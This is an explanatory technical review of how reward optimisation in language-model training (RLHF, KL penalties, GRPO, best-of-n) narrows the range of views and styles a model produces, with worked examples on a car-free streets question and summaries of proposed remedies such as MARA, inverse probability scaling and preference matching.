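# Preserving diversity of views and styles under reward-guided generation

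## The basic ideas: reward-guided generation, quality-diversity search and pluralism

Reward-guided generation means steering a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, towards outputs that score highly on some measure of quality. Developers of the leading language models do this during training, and it is a large part of why the models are pleasant to use. It also tends to cause mode collapse, in which the model's outputs concentrate on a few answers even though other good ones exist. Quality-diversity search is instead designed to keep the best example found of each kind of solution. It comes from evolutionary computation, which develops solutions to a problem by repeated variation and selection. A separate literature on pluralism covers how an AI model should treat questions on which people reasonably disagree.

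One such question is whether the city should expand car-free streets. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give three possible answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. Suppose someone asks a model this question a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, and fifty answers favour broad expansion, thirty favour exemptions and twenty favour current access. Some are blunt, some are chatty, and one opens with a story about a bakery and its delivery van.

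Suppose the developer then trains the model towards a reward and someone asks the question another hundred times. The model has lost diversity of style if the answers still split 50, 30 and 20 but all open with the same courteous sentence followed by five bullet points. Alternatively, the answers might vary in length and tone as much as before while 97 of them recommend expansion with exemptions. A reader skimming them could easily miss this loss of diversity in views because the answers still look varied.

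### Training a model towards a reward

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

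P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Software produces an answer by drawing one token after another from these probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Asking it a hundred times draws a hundred samples, and the share of them that favours broad expansion estimates the total probability of all texts that favour it, whatever their style. Training can shift that total even if nobody intends it to.

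A model fresh from pretraining on web text only continues text. When Lambert had one such model complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it produced George W. Bush's name and then fragments about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning fixes this by continuing to train the model to predict the next token, but only on well-chosen questions with good answers. OpenAI needed only about 10,000 examples for this stage of training InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for what follows.

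A reward model scores each answer with a single number. It learns to do this from many comparisons in which a person or another AI model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Lambert points out that a single score at best reduces preferences with many dimensions to one, so clarity, warmth and political lean are all combined on one scale.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the high-scoring ones. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, pushing too hard on its scores produces answers that score well and read badly. Developers guard against this with a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was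 before reward optimisation. Training maximises

expected reward − β · KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum, over all outputs y, of P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact optimum of this trade-off is reward tilting: multiply the reference probability of each output by exp(reward/β) and renormalise.

The car-free example shows how little protection the penalty can offer. Suppose the reference model splits 50/30/20, with exemptions at 30%, and the new model always recommends exemptions, using the same mix of texts for that view as before. The KL divergence is log(1/0.3), or about 1.20, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.12 units of reward. If answers with exemptions beat the reference model's average reward by more than that, a model that has collapsed onto this one view scores higher on the penalized objective than the unchanged reference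 model.

As for styles, Lambert prints two answers to the same question from models in the Tülu 3 family. The first model had only supervised fine-tuning, while the second was also trained on preference pairs, using a method that has the same goal as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. The content is similar, but the second answer is longer and full of numbered points and headings. One pair of answers proves little, but it fits a bias towards length that Lambert describes as common among models with this kind of training.

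Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the software draws n answers to a prompt, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring. (Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers.) Best-of-n quickly narrows the range of views that users see. If 30% of a model's answers recommend exemptions and the reward model scores every such answer above every other, best-of-ten returns one whenever the ten draws include at least one, which happens about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Users then see almost nothing but this minority view, though the model can still generate all three.

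*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, introduced a more recent reinforcement learning algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 have an average of 0.425 and a standard deviation of about 0.19, so their advantages are roughly 1.4, −0.7, 0.4 and −1.2. Training makes answers like the first and third more likely and answers like the other two less likely. GRPO does not need the second network that older methods such as PPO used to predict the expected reward.

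This calculation does not depend on whether the answers differ from one another, so if the two best answers in a group are near-copies, training reinforces both. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If a reward model scores exemptions slightly above broad expansion, and the answers in a group differ in nothing else that affects the score, training pushes towards exemptions as strongly as if the gap had been large. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division to correct a bias in how training weights easy and hard problems, not to preserve diversity.

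### Four levels of diversity, and how to measure difference

Researchers use the word "diversity" for several things that one model can have in very different amounts.

- Across repeated samples: does the hundredth answer to the car-free question differ from the first?
- Within one response: does a single answer lay out several positions, or argue for one?
- Across prompts: do answers about streets, poetry and tax all share the same skeleton and the same opening?
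- Across models: do systems from different companies recommend the same thing?

Variety within a response, across one model's samples and across different models can each easily exist without the others. A model that writes the same essay presenting three views every time has variety within each response but none across samples. Ten models that each stick to a different view could together cover all the views, but a customer who uses only one of them would see only one view.

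To put a number on difference, several studies use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text, and a neural network produces it in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) illustrates the idea with two sentences about cold weather that share few words, and a third about a dog asleep on a sofa. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the weather sentences had the vectors (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), and the dog sentence had (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), the two weather sentences would have a similarity of 0.99, while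 the first weather sentence and the dog sentence would have a similarity of 0.28.

Embeddings are appealing partly because they are fast to compare. A hundred answers make 4,950 pairs, and ten thousand make almost fifty million. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which introduced a widely used embedding model, reports that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took 65 hours when a network had to process every pair together, and about five seconds with embeddings.

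Two texts can be close in meaning and still disagree, which is a problem when using embedding similarity to study views. "The city should expand car-free streets" and "The city should not expand car-free streets" have the same subject and nearly the same words. The cosine formula doesn't guarantee that an embedding will put them far apart, and an embedding that mostly tracks topic would put them close together. A change in average similarity is decent evidence about wording and subject matter, but using it as evidence about lost views requires a separate check of the texts' stances.

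### From novelty search to quality-diversity

Quality-diversity search grew out of a problem with evolutionary algorithms, which usually score each candidate by its progress towards a goal and breed from the best. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that this often leads to dead ends, because the steps that eventually reach a goal need not look like progress. They compared the problem to a finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together first to escape.

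Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley first described in 2008, ignores the goal. It scores a candidate by the average distance between its behaviour and that of its k nearest neighbours, drawn from both the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared. Lehman and Stanley tested it on simulated robots in a hard maze whose dead ends ran close to the exit. Rewarding robots for finishing near the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, no better than breeding from robots at random, which solved it in 4. Novelty search, which rewarded robots for finishing where none had finished before, solved it in 39.

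In the same paper, Lehman and Stanley also removed two of the maze's outer walls, so robots could be novel by wandering off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding progress solved it in 2. Language is probably closer to this open maze. There is endless gibberish that nobody has written before, so a search for new texts also needs some notion of quality.

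Novelty search with local competition, also from 2011, brought back selection for quality, but candidates competed only against others that behaved similarly. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, simplified the idea into MAP-Elites, which varies stored solutions and keeps the best in each cell of a grid defined by features the user chooses. In their example, a robot designer chooses height and weight, and the algorithm looks for the fastest robot at every combination of the two, including tall, heavy robots that a search for speed alone would not pick. Mouret and Clune called the paper a preliminary draft and said they would redo its experiments, but Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, call MAP-Elites the most widely used quality-diversity method.

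Ordinary optimisation looks for the one solution x with the highest quality Q(x). *Quality Diversity* (2016), a paper that set out a common framework for the field, divides the space of possible behaviours into niches N₁, …, Nₜ and defines the goal as finding the solution with the highest Q in each. It treats all niches as equally important, so the best solution in a low-scoring niche is kept even when it scores below solutions rejected from a high-scoring one.

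For the car-free question, a grid might combine three positions with four tones, making twelve cells. The best blunt defence of current access keeps its cell even if the reward model rates a warm case for exemptions much higher. But if the designer had chosen tone and length as the features instead, every cell could hold an argument for exemptions, and the search would still count as successful by its own measure.

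Quality-diversity search is also vulnerable to noisy scores, and reward model scores are generally noisy. Flageat and colleagues note that the standard algorithms evaluate each solution only once. If a sensor glitch makes a slow walking robot appear fast, it can replace a better one in its cell and stay there, because no accurately measured robot will match its recorded speed. Errors in the features can also reduce diversity. If a sensor wrongly records a fast four-legged walk as three-legged, that walk can replace the real three-legged ones, and the collection loses a kind of solution it was meant to preserve.

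### Three kinds of pluralism

A set of answers can be varied without fairly representing what people think. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposed three definitions of what a pluralistic model would do, and most later work builds on them.

Overton pluralism means that one response presents the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population agree with it. If asked about car-free streets, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain the cases for broad expansion, for exemptions and for current access in one reply. Somebody has to decide which views fall inside the window, and if it is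 too wide, the model presents fringe positions as comparable to well-supported ones.

Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully takes a requested perspective. In Wu and Bodhwani's version of the example, the user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, and a good reply reasons from that priority throughout. A reply that changes with the request may still be unfaithful, since a model can respond to the name of a group with a stereotype. Developers also have to decide which perspectives they won't let a model adopt.

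A model shows distributional pluralism when, over many samples, it gives each answer as often as a population does. If residents split 50/30/20, a hundred answers from the model should too. This suits a researcher who wants to try out a survey on a model before paying for human respondents. It suits someone seeking advice less well, because they get one view chosen at random, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that it would reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. It also requires choosing a population, which is hard for a chatbot with users all over the world.

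A model can match a population's overall answers exactly and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

The definitions also concern different levels of diversity. Overton pluralism concerns variety within one response, distributional pluralism concerns repeated samples, and steerable pluralism concerns what happens when the prompt changes. A fall in diversity across samples is therefore not always a loss of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that RLHF may push models towards Overton pluralism to the extent that users prefer such answers, and a model that learned this thoroughly might give the same balanced survey of car-free streets in every sample. Wu and Bodhwani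 observe that concentration is not always a fault either, since a model that matches a population should mostly give one answer where that population mostly agrees.

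## Why optimising a reward concentrates a model on few answers

With common settings, the exact optimum of the usual training objective puts nearly all of its probability on one answer. Even a training run that worked perfectly would therefore end in mode collapse, so more data or a better algorithm for the same objective would not fix it.

### The optimum of reward minus penalty

Take one prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the new model gives answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. In this notation, expected reward minus the KL penalty is

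J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Taking −β outside and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)] )

The part in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), makes it one:

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

In terms of G, the objective is

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ G)

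Z does not depend on the new model, so training can only change the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = G, which is reward tilting. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give this derivation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and then examine the shape of G.

Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, because the sum covers every possible text. It cancels, however, when one compares two answers:

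log(G(y₁) / G(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β

Suppose the question about car-free streets has only three possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The reward model scores exemptions at 0.9, broad expansion at 0.8 and current access at 0.7. Because the reference probabilities are equal, only the rewards affect the odds between two answers, and each gap of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by exp(0.1/β).

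| β | Exemptions (0.9) | Broad expansion (0.8) | Current access (0.7) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% | 0.807 |
| 0.1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.858 |
| 0.05 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.885 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 0% | 0.900 |

Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the average reward by only 0.015, but the two lower-scoring answers together fall from 13% of the samples to about one sample in 22,000.

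In a real model, a huge number of texts can express each view. A view's share of G is proportional to its reference share times the average of exp(R/β) over its texts, and at small β a few top-scoring texts dominate that average. Tilting therefore narrows style as well as views. The answers that remain likely all recommend exemptions and tend to have whatever length and layout the reward model scores highest.

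### When rewards or starting probabilities differ

GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer exp(100) times as likely as the other, a number with 44 digits. Few people would trust a reward model enough to justify such odds between answers scored 0.8 and 0.9. An entropy bonus, which adds reward for spreading probability widely, has the same weakness. When it is used alone with strength η, the optimal distribution is proportional to exp(R/η), so the odds still grow exponentially with the reward gap.

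Correct answers usually get equal rewards in mathematics training, where software gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. The reward term then cancels out of the ratio between two correct answers, so they keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. If all three car-free answers scored 0.9 and the reference model split 50/30/20, the optimum would also split 50/30/20, whatever the value of β. This doesn't really seem like mode collapse if the reference model was varied. It becomes a problem when the reference model was already lopsided. If it used one correct method a hundred times as often as another, the optimum does too, and weakening the penalty doesn't change that ratio.

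When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, two answers can tie at one particular β:

β = (R(y₂) − R(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

Suppose the scores are the original ones and the reference model gives broad expansion a probability of 50%, exemptions 30% and current access 20%. Broad expansion and exemptions tie at β = 0.1 / log(5/3), or about 0.196, where each gets 44.6% and current access gets 10.7%. Exemptions, which have the highest score, lead when β is below that value, and broad expansion leads when it is above. Current access is the least likely answer at every positive β, because it has both the lowest score and the lowest starting probability.

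GX-Chen and colleagues checked this formula on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs and two good regions, one with reward 0.75 and the other with reward 1.0 but a lower reference probability. The formula predicts that the preference between the regions switches at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained model's preference did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. The paper's title slightly overstates its result, because a penalised objective can have a varied optimum if β happens to suit the particular rewards and starting probabilities. However, a developer sets one β for millions of prompts.

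### Why forward KL is not a cure

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the "reverse" form, which researchers often describe as mode-seeking. They describe the forward form, KL(π_ref ‖ π), as mass-covering. These descriptions suggest that swapping the order would be an easy cure for collapse.

These descriptions come from problems where the model is too simple for its target. Fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks using reverse KL puts the curve over one peak, while using forward KL spreads it across both. A model flexible enough to match both peaks can do so with either KL, and GX-Chen and colleagues argue that large language models are closer to this case.

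Swapping the penalty also changes the optimum itself, which becomes

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the three equally likely answers this gives about 79%, 14% and 8% at β = 0.05, and 95%, 3% and 2% at β = 0.01. That is noticeably gentler than the reverse form. At β = 0.001, though, the top answer still gets 99.5%. Correct answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio, so a rare one stays rare.

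GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, in general, training with this penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed target. The forward KL's reputation for covering everything comes from minimising it towards a fixed target, which is a different calculation.

### MARA: changing the reward so that good answers tie

The tie condition suggests a remedy, which GX-Chen and colleagues call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer picks a threshold τ for what counts as a good answer. Among the answers that reach it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Answers below the threshold keep their reward, and every answer at or above it gets

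R(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The added term exactly offsets the difference in reference probability. After tilting, every answer above the threshold has the same probability as the anchor.

In the example with equal starting probabilities, if τ is 0.75 and exemptions is the anchor, broad expansion also gets a reward of 0.9. At β = 0.05, the optimum gives these two answers 49.5% each and current access 0.9%. If τ is 0.7 instead, all three get a third. If the reference model splits 50/30/20 and τ is 0.75, broad expansion becomes the anchor with its score of 0.8, and the reward for exemptions falls from 0.9 to about 0.826. The optimum then gives broad expansion and exemptions 48.7% each and current access 2.6%.

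MARA's effect depends on the threshold, and it does nothing for a view that scores just below it. It equalises the probability of whole texts, so a view with a thousand acceptable phrasings gets a thousand times the probability of a view with one. In practice, the algorithm works on the batch of answers the model has just produced, so it cannot raise the probability of an answer the model never samples.

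In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, had to generate a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and it received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary training, across a range of β values and random seeds, the model ended up producing only one number in all but one run. In most runs that number was 1, which the model already favoured. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to give both numbers about equally often.

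GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real chat prompts with a reward model, and drew ten answers to each test prompt. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers.

| Model | Reward from a second reward model | Variety of word sequences | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
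|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the highest rewards on the test prompts and the most varied wording. Its gain in distinct answers is modest compared with the standard errors of about 0.25. Embedding diversity, the average cosine distance between answers, fell in every trained model, and MARA did not restore it.

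A third experiment used a model that generates drug molecules, with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations. On one task, MARA found 6,834 unique molecules with a reward above 0.80, while REINVENT, a standard method in the field, found 6,569. A measure of how many structurally separate groups the molecules formed was 59 for MARA and 67 for REINVENT, a difference within the noise. MARA showed no sign of finding more kinds of molecule, which is consistent with its having no information about kinds.

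### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same tilting formula. They train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to catch them, and they give each model a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. An appendix offers a proof that this regularisation prevents mode collapse. The proof uses the fact that the exponential of any finite number is positive, so an answer with positive probability in the reference model also has positive probability at the optimum.

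The proof is correct, but it concerns only whether an answer is possible, while users notice how often it appears. At β = 0.01 in the three-answer example, current access has a probability of about one in 485 million. Someone who asked a hundred times would have less than a 0.5% chance of seeing any answer other than exemptions. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-scoring answers as the penalty weakens.

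*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the penalty helps. The researchers trained a very small transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points, with a reward of 1 for any valid route. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the pairs of start and destination it was trained on, and its routes kept getting less varied afterwards. By the end, a hundred samples for the same pair all gave the same route.

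Wang and colleagues prove that this collapse comes from the updates. The unpenalised objective cannot explain it, since every mixture of valid routes earns the same reward. Once all routes are correct, the average update is zero, but each update still reinforces whichever routes the model happened to sample. On average, these random changes move the model further from an even spread across routes. Something similar may have happened in the experiment with 1 and 2, because the exact optimum there preserves the starting ratio and would never favour 2 alone.

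With a KL penalty, Wang and colleagues' model kept many routes but made more mistakes, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. When the reference model rarely used a good route, the penalty keeps that route's probability from falling but also stops it from becoming common.

How far the protection extends depends on the reward gap relative to β. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study training on mathematics and code, and group solutions into "strategies" that the updates strengthen or weaken together. They prove that for any share of probability short of 100%, the optimum puts at least that share on one strategy once the gap between the best and second-best strategy, divided by β, passes a finite threshold. This holds for the KL penalty and for Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative. In the three-answer example, exemptions get more than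 99% of the probability when β falls below about 0.022. In their experiments, GRPO with either penalty also lost its variety of strategies late in training, and its accuracy then dropped abruptly. Knowing how β compares with typical reward gaps is therefore more useful to a developer than knowing that a penalty is present.

### Blaming the expected reward itself

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path that training takes. The model draws answer i with probability pᵢ, so it also updates on that answer in proportion to pᵢ. With aᵢ for the advantage, the answer's reward minus the current average, they show that under idealised training on expected reward alone

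d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

At the start of the three-answer example, the average reward is 0.8, so exemptions have an advantage of 0.1 and broad expansion has none. Suppose exemptions grow to 60% of the model's answers, with broad expansion at 25% and current access at 15%. The average reward is now 0.845. Broad expansion has an advantage of −0.045, so training makes it less likely, although its reward has not changed. Exemptions have a smaller advantage than before, but the model draws them more often, so the total push on them is as strong as at the start.

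Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, even among equally good answers, needs qualifying. If every answer scores the same, all advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change. If two good answers tie and a bad one remains, the more common good answer pulls ahead for as long as the model still makes mistakes. Collapse is also not inevitable with a strong KL penalty, since the optimum at β = 1 was close to an even split. Sinha and colleagues fairly describe the penalty as only opposing the pressure to collapse, but a large enough β prevents collapse.

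Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by its current probability. The push on answer i becomes

rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rₖ

which is zero when the answer's probability equals its share of the total reward. The three scores sum to 2.4, so exemptions grow until they reach 0.9/2.4, or 37.5%, and then stop. Broad expansion settles at 33.3% and current access at 29.2%.

These percentages depend on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every score would change them to 35%, 33% and 31%, and subtracting 0.7 would change them to 67%, 33% and 0%. Such shifts don't affect reward tilting, because the constant cancels in the ratio. The comparisons used to train a reward model determine only the differences between scores, so its zero is often arbitrary and some scores may be negative. Inverse probability scaling is therefore better suited to tasks where a score of zero has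 a clear meaning, such as those graded 1 or 0 by a checker.

Sinha and colleagues estimate each probability from a GRPO group. If seven of ten answers recommend exemptions, two recommend broad expansion and one recommends current access, the scaled rewards are about 1.3, 4 and 7. A floor on the estimated probability stops very rare answers from getting extreme rewards.

A test of inverse probability scaling used a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers. It measured the share of valid answers that the trained model found under a fixed sampling budget. On cause-and-effect puzzles, the model found 43.9% with inverse probability scaling and 16.0% with ordinary GRPO. The shares were 90.0% and 31.6% on reconstructing block structures, and 60.7% and 9.5% on logical expressions. These gains are large, but the method is sensitive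 to its settings. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, with the same floor throughout, the model found 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64.

Counting also requires a rule for when two answers are the same. This is easy for graphs or molecules, but two essays in favour of exemptions never match word for word, so someone would first have to sort the essays by view. In a small grid experiment with two equally good destinations, 35 routes led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO ended up choosing the first destination almost every time. Inverse probability scaling kept the two destinations in balance but still settled on a few routes to each. Similarly, the method could preserve all three positions on car-free streets while the answers for each position became nearly identical in style.

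### Should a model give varied answers at all?

All these remedies assume that collapse onto the best answer is bad. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) defend that assumption in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and x* were the best text, they write, "we still would not want the LM to generate only x*". They argue that a language model should represent a distribution over texts, but reward maximisation treats it as a device for choosing one action. They read the tilting formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence. On this view, developers should first decide which distribution they want and then choose an algorithm to approximate it.

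Several readers disagreed in the comments on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog version of the paper. One argued that the optimal action is not random and that a model should usually give the output it believes is best. If somebody wants ten different attempts at a problem, the reward should reflect that, for example by scoring each attempt on whether it works given that the earlier ones failed, so that near-copies score low. This commenter thought staying close to the distribution of web text seemed like a hack and an odd way to get useful variety. Another wrote that anyone who thinks diversity matters should put it in the objective.

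Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that in translation or summarisation, only the single best output may matter. They answer that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. A defender in the comments added that if feedback will always be flawed, staying near existing data limits how far a model can exploit the flaws. These are good reasons to keep a distribution, but it may not be a varied one, since a posterior can put 99.995% of its probability on exemptions. The paper credits the KL penalty with maintaining the original model's diversity, and GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis shows how much that depends on β.

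The commenters' advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because an ordinary reward model scores each answer separately. Expected reward is a weighted average of those scores, so a mix of answers can never score higher than the best answer in it. Changing the scores of individual answers can at most make some of them tie. To favour variety, the objective has to depend on the other answers, as in the example of repeated attempts, or on the model's own probabilities, as with a KL penalty or inverse probability scaling.

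When a question has one best answer, as in arithmetic, the commenters seem right to favour concentration, because varying the answers only makes the model less accurate. The case for concentrating is much weaker for a question like whether to make streets car-free, where a reward gap of 0.1 between two positions may reflect only disagreement among the raters.

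## When raters disagree: how a majority preference becomes almost every answer

Reward models learn to score answers from human comparisons, and raters often disagree about which answer to a contested question is better. Standard training converts the size of the majority into a gap in reward, and reward tilting then multiplies the majority's odds. With a common setting of β, an answer that 60% of raters prefer can make up 98% of the model's output.

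### From votes to rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. It gives each answer a reward R and assumes that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. If a share p of raters prefers y₁ and d is the gap in reward, it maximises

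p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The slope of this expression is p − σ(d), so the best gap is the one where σ(d) equals p:

R₁ − R₂ = log(p / (1 − p))

A 60/40 split therefore produces a gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41. An 80/20 split produces a gap of 1.39, and a 99/1 split produces one of 4.6. A split of 52.5 to 47.5 would produce the gaps of 0.1 in the car-free example.

The reward gap depends on how many raters prefer an answer, not on how strongly they prefer it. If 60% of raters slightly prefer exemptions and 40% would hate them, exemptions still get the higher reward.

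### What happens to a 60/40 split

Putting this gap into the tilting formula gives the odds of the majority answer at the optimum:

(odds in the reference model) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If the reference model gives each answer 50%, the odds of the majority answer at β = 1 are 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters' 60/40 split. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority answer 98.3% of the time. Both figures change if the reference model already favors one answer.

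| Reference model's share for the majority answer | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 27.3% | 93.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 36.8% |

At β = 1, the reference model's lean mostly determines how often each answer appears, while at β = 0.1 the raters' majority preference does. At β = 0.01, the raters' odds of 1.5 become about 4 × 10¹⁷, and almost every output gives the majority answer in all four rows.

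Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. In their example, raters split 80/20, and even at β = 0.1, the gentlest setting in that range, the model gives the minority's answer only 0.0001% of the time.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates another problem, caused by small majorities, with two nearly tied answers. Without a penalty, the optimal model always gives the answer with slightly more support, and a tiny shift in opinion flips it to the other. A weak penalty barely helps. At β = 0.01 with a neutral reference model, a 51/49 split among raters becomes a 98/2 split in the model's answers, and if two raters in every hundred change their minds, it becomes 2/98.

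Dropping the reward model does not solve this. Nash learning from human feedback treats preferences as a game and looks for a model whose answers no other model's answers would beat more than half the time. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers, the model that meets this condition always gives that answer. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that this kind of game cannot be made to produce answers in the same proportions as raters prefer them.

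### Preference collapse and preference matching

The University of Pennsylvania announced work by Jiancong Xiao, Weijie Su, Qi Long and others on "preference collapse", which it describes as training that favours majority opinions and marginalises minority ones. The analysis that Xiao and colleagues published in 2024 also covers the reverse case, in which the majority view almost disappears. In the last row of the table, at β = 1, most raters prefer an answer that the model gives only 1.5% of the time, because the reference model hardly ever gave it.

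Xiao and colleagues checked how often reference models are this lopsided by generating two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B, and again with the smaller OPT-1.3B, and comparing their probabilities. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is part of the cause, since each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of one half, a text of 100 tokens is 1,024 times as likely as one of 110. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about views, because a view's total probability is spread over many texts of different lengths.

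Xiao and colleagues then asked what regulariser would make the optimum reproduce the raters' proportions. Their condition, preference matching, is

π(y) = exp(R(y)) / Σ exp(R(y′))

where the sum covers all possible answers. With only two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry probability itself, so a 60/40 split among raters stays 60/40.

Suppose the regulariser is an unknown function g of the probability that the model gives an answer, so that training maximises Σ πᵢ (Rᵢ + g(πᵢ)). At the maximum, Rᵢ + g(πᵢ) + πᵢ g′(πᵢ) has the same value for every answer. Preference matching also requires Rᵢ to equal log πᵢ plus a constant. Together these give

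d/dπ [π g(π)] = −log π + constant

and integrating gives g(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The two constants add the same amount to the objective whatever the model does, which leaves −log π. Its average is the model's entropy, so the regulariser is an entropy bonus used alone, with a strength of exactly 1. The ordinary KL penalty does the same only if β is 1 and the reference model gives every possible text the same probability.

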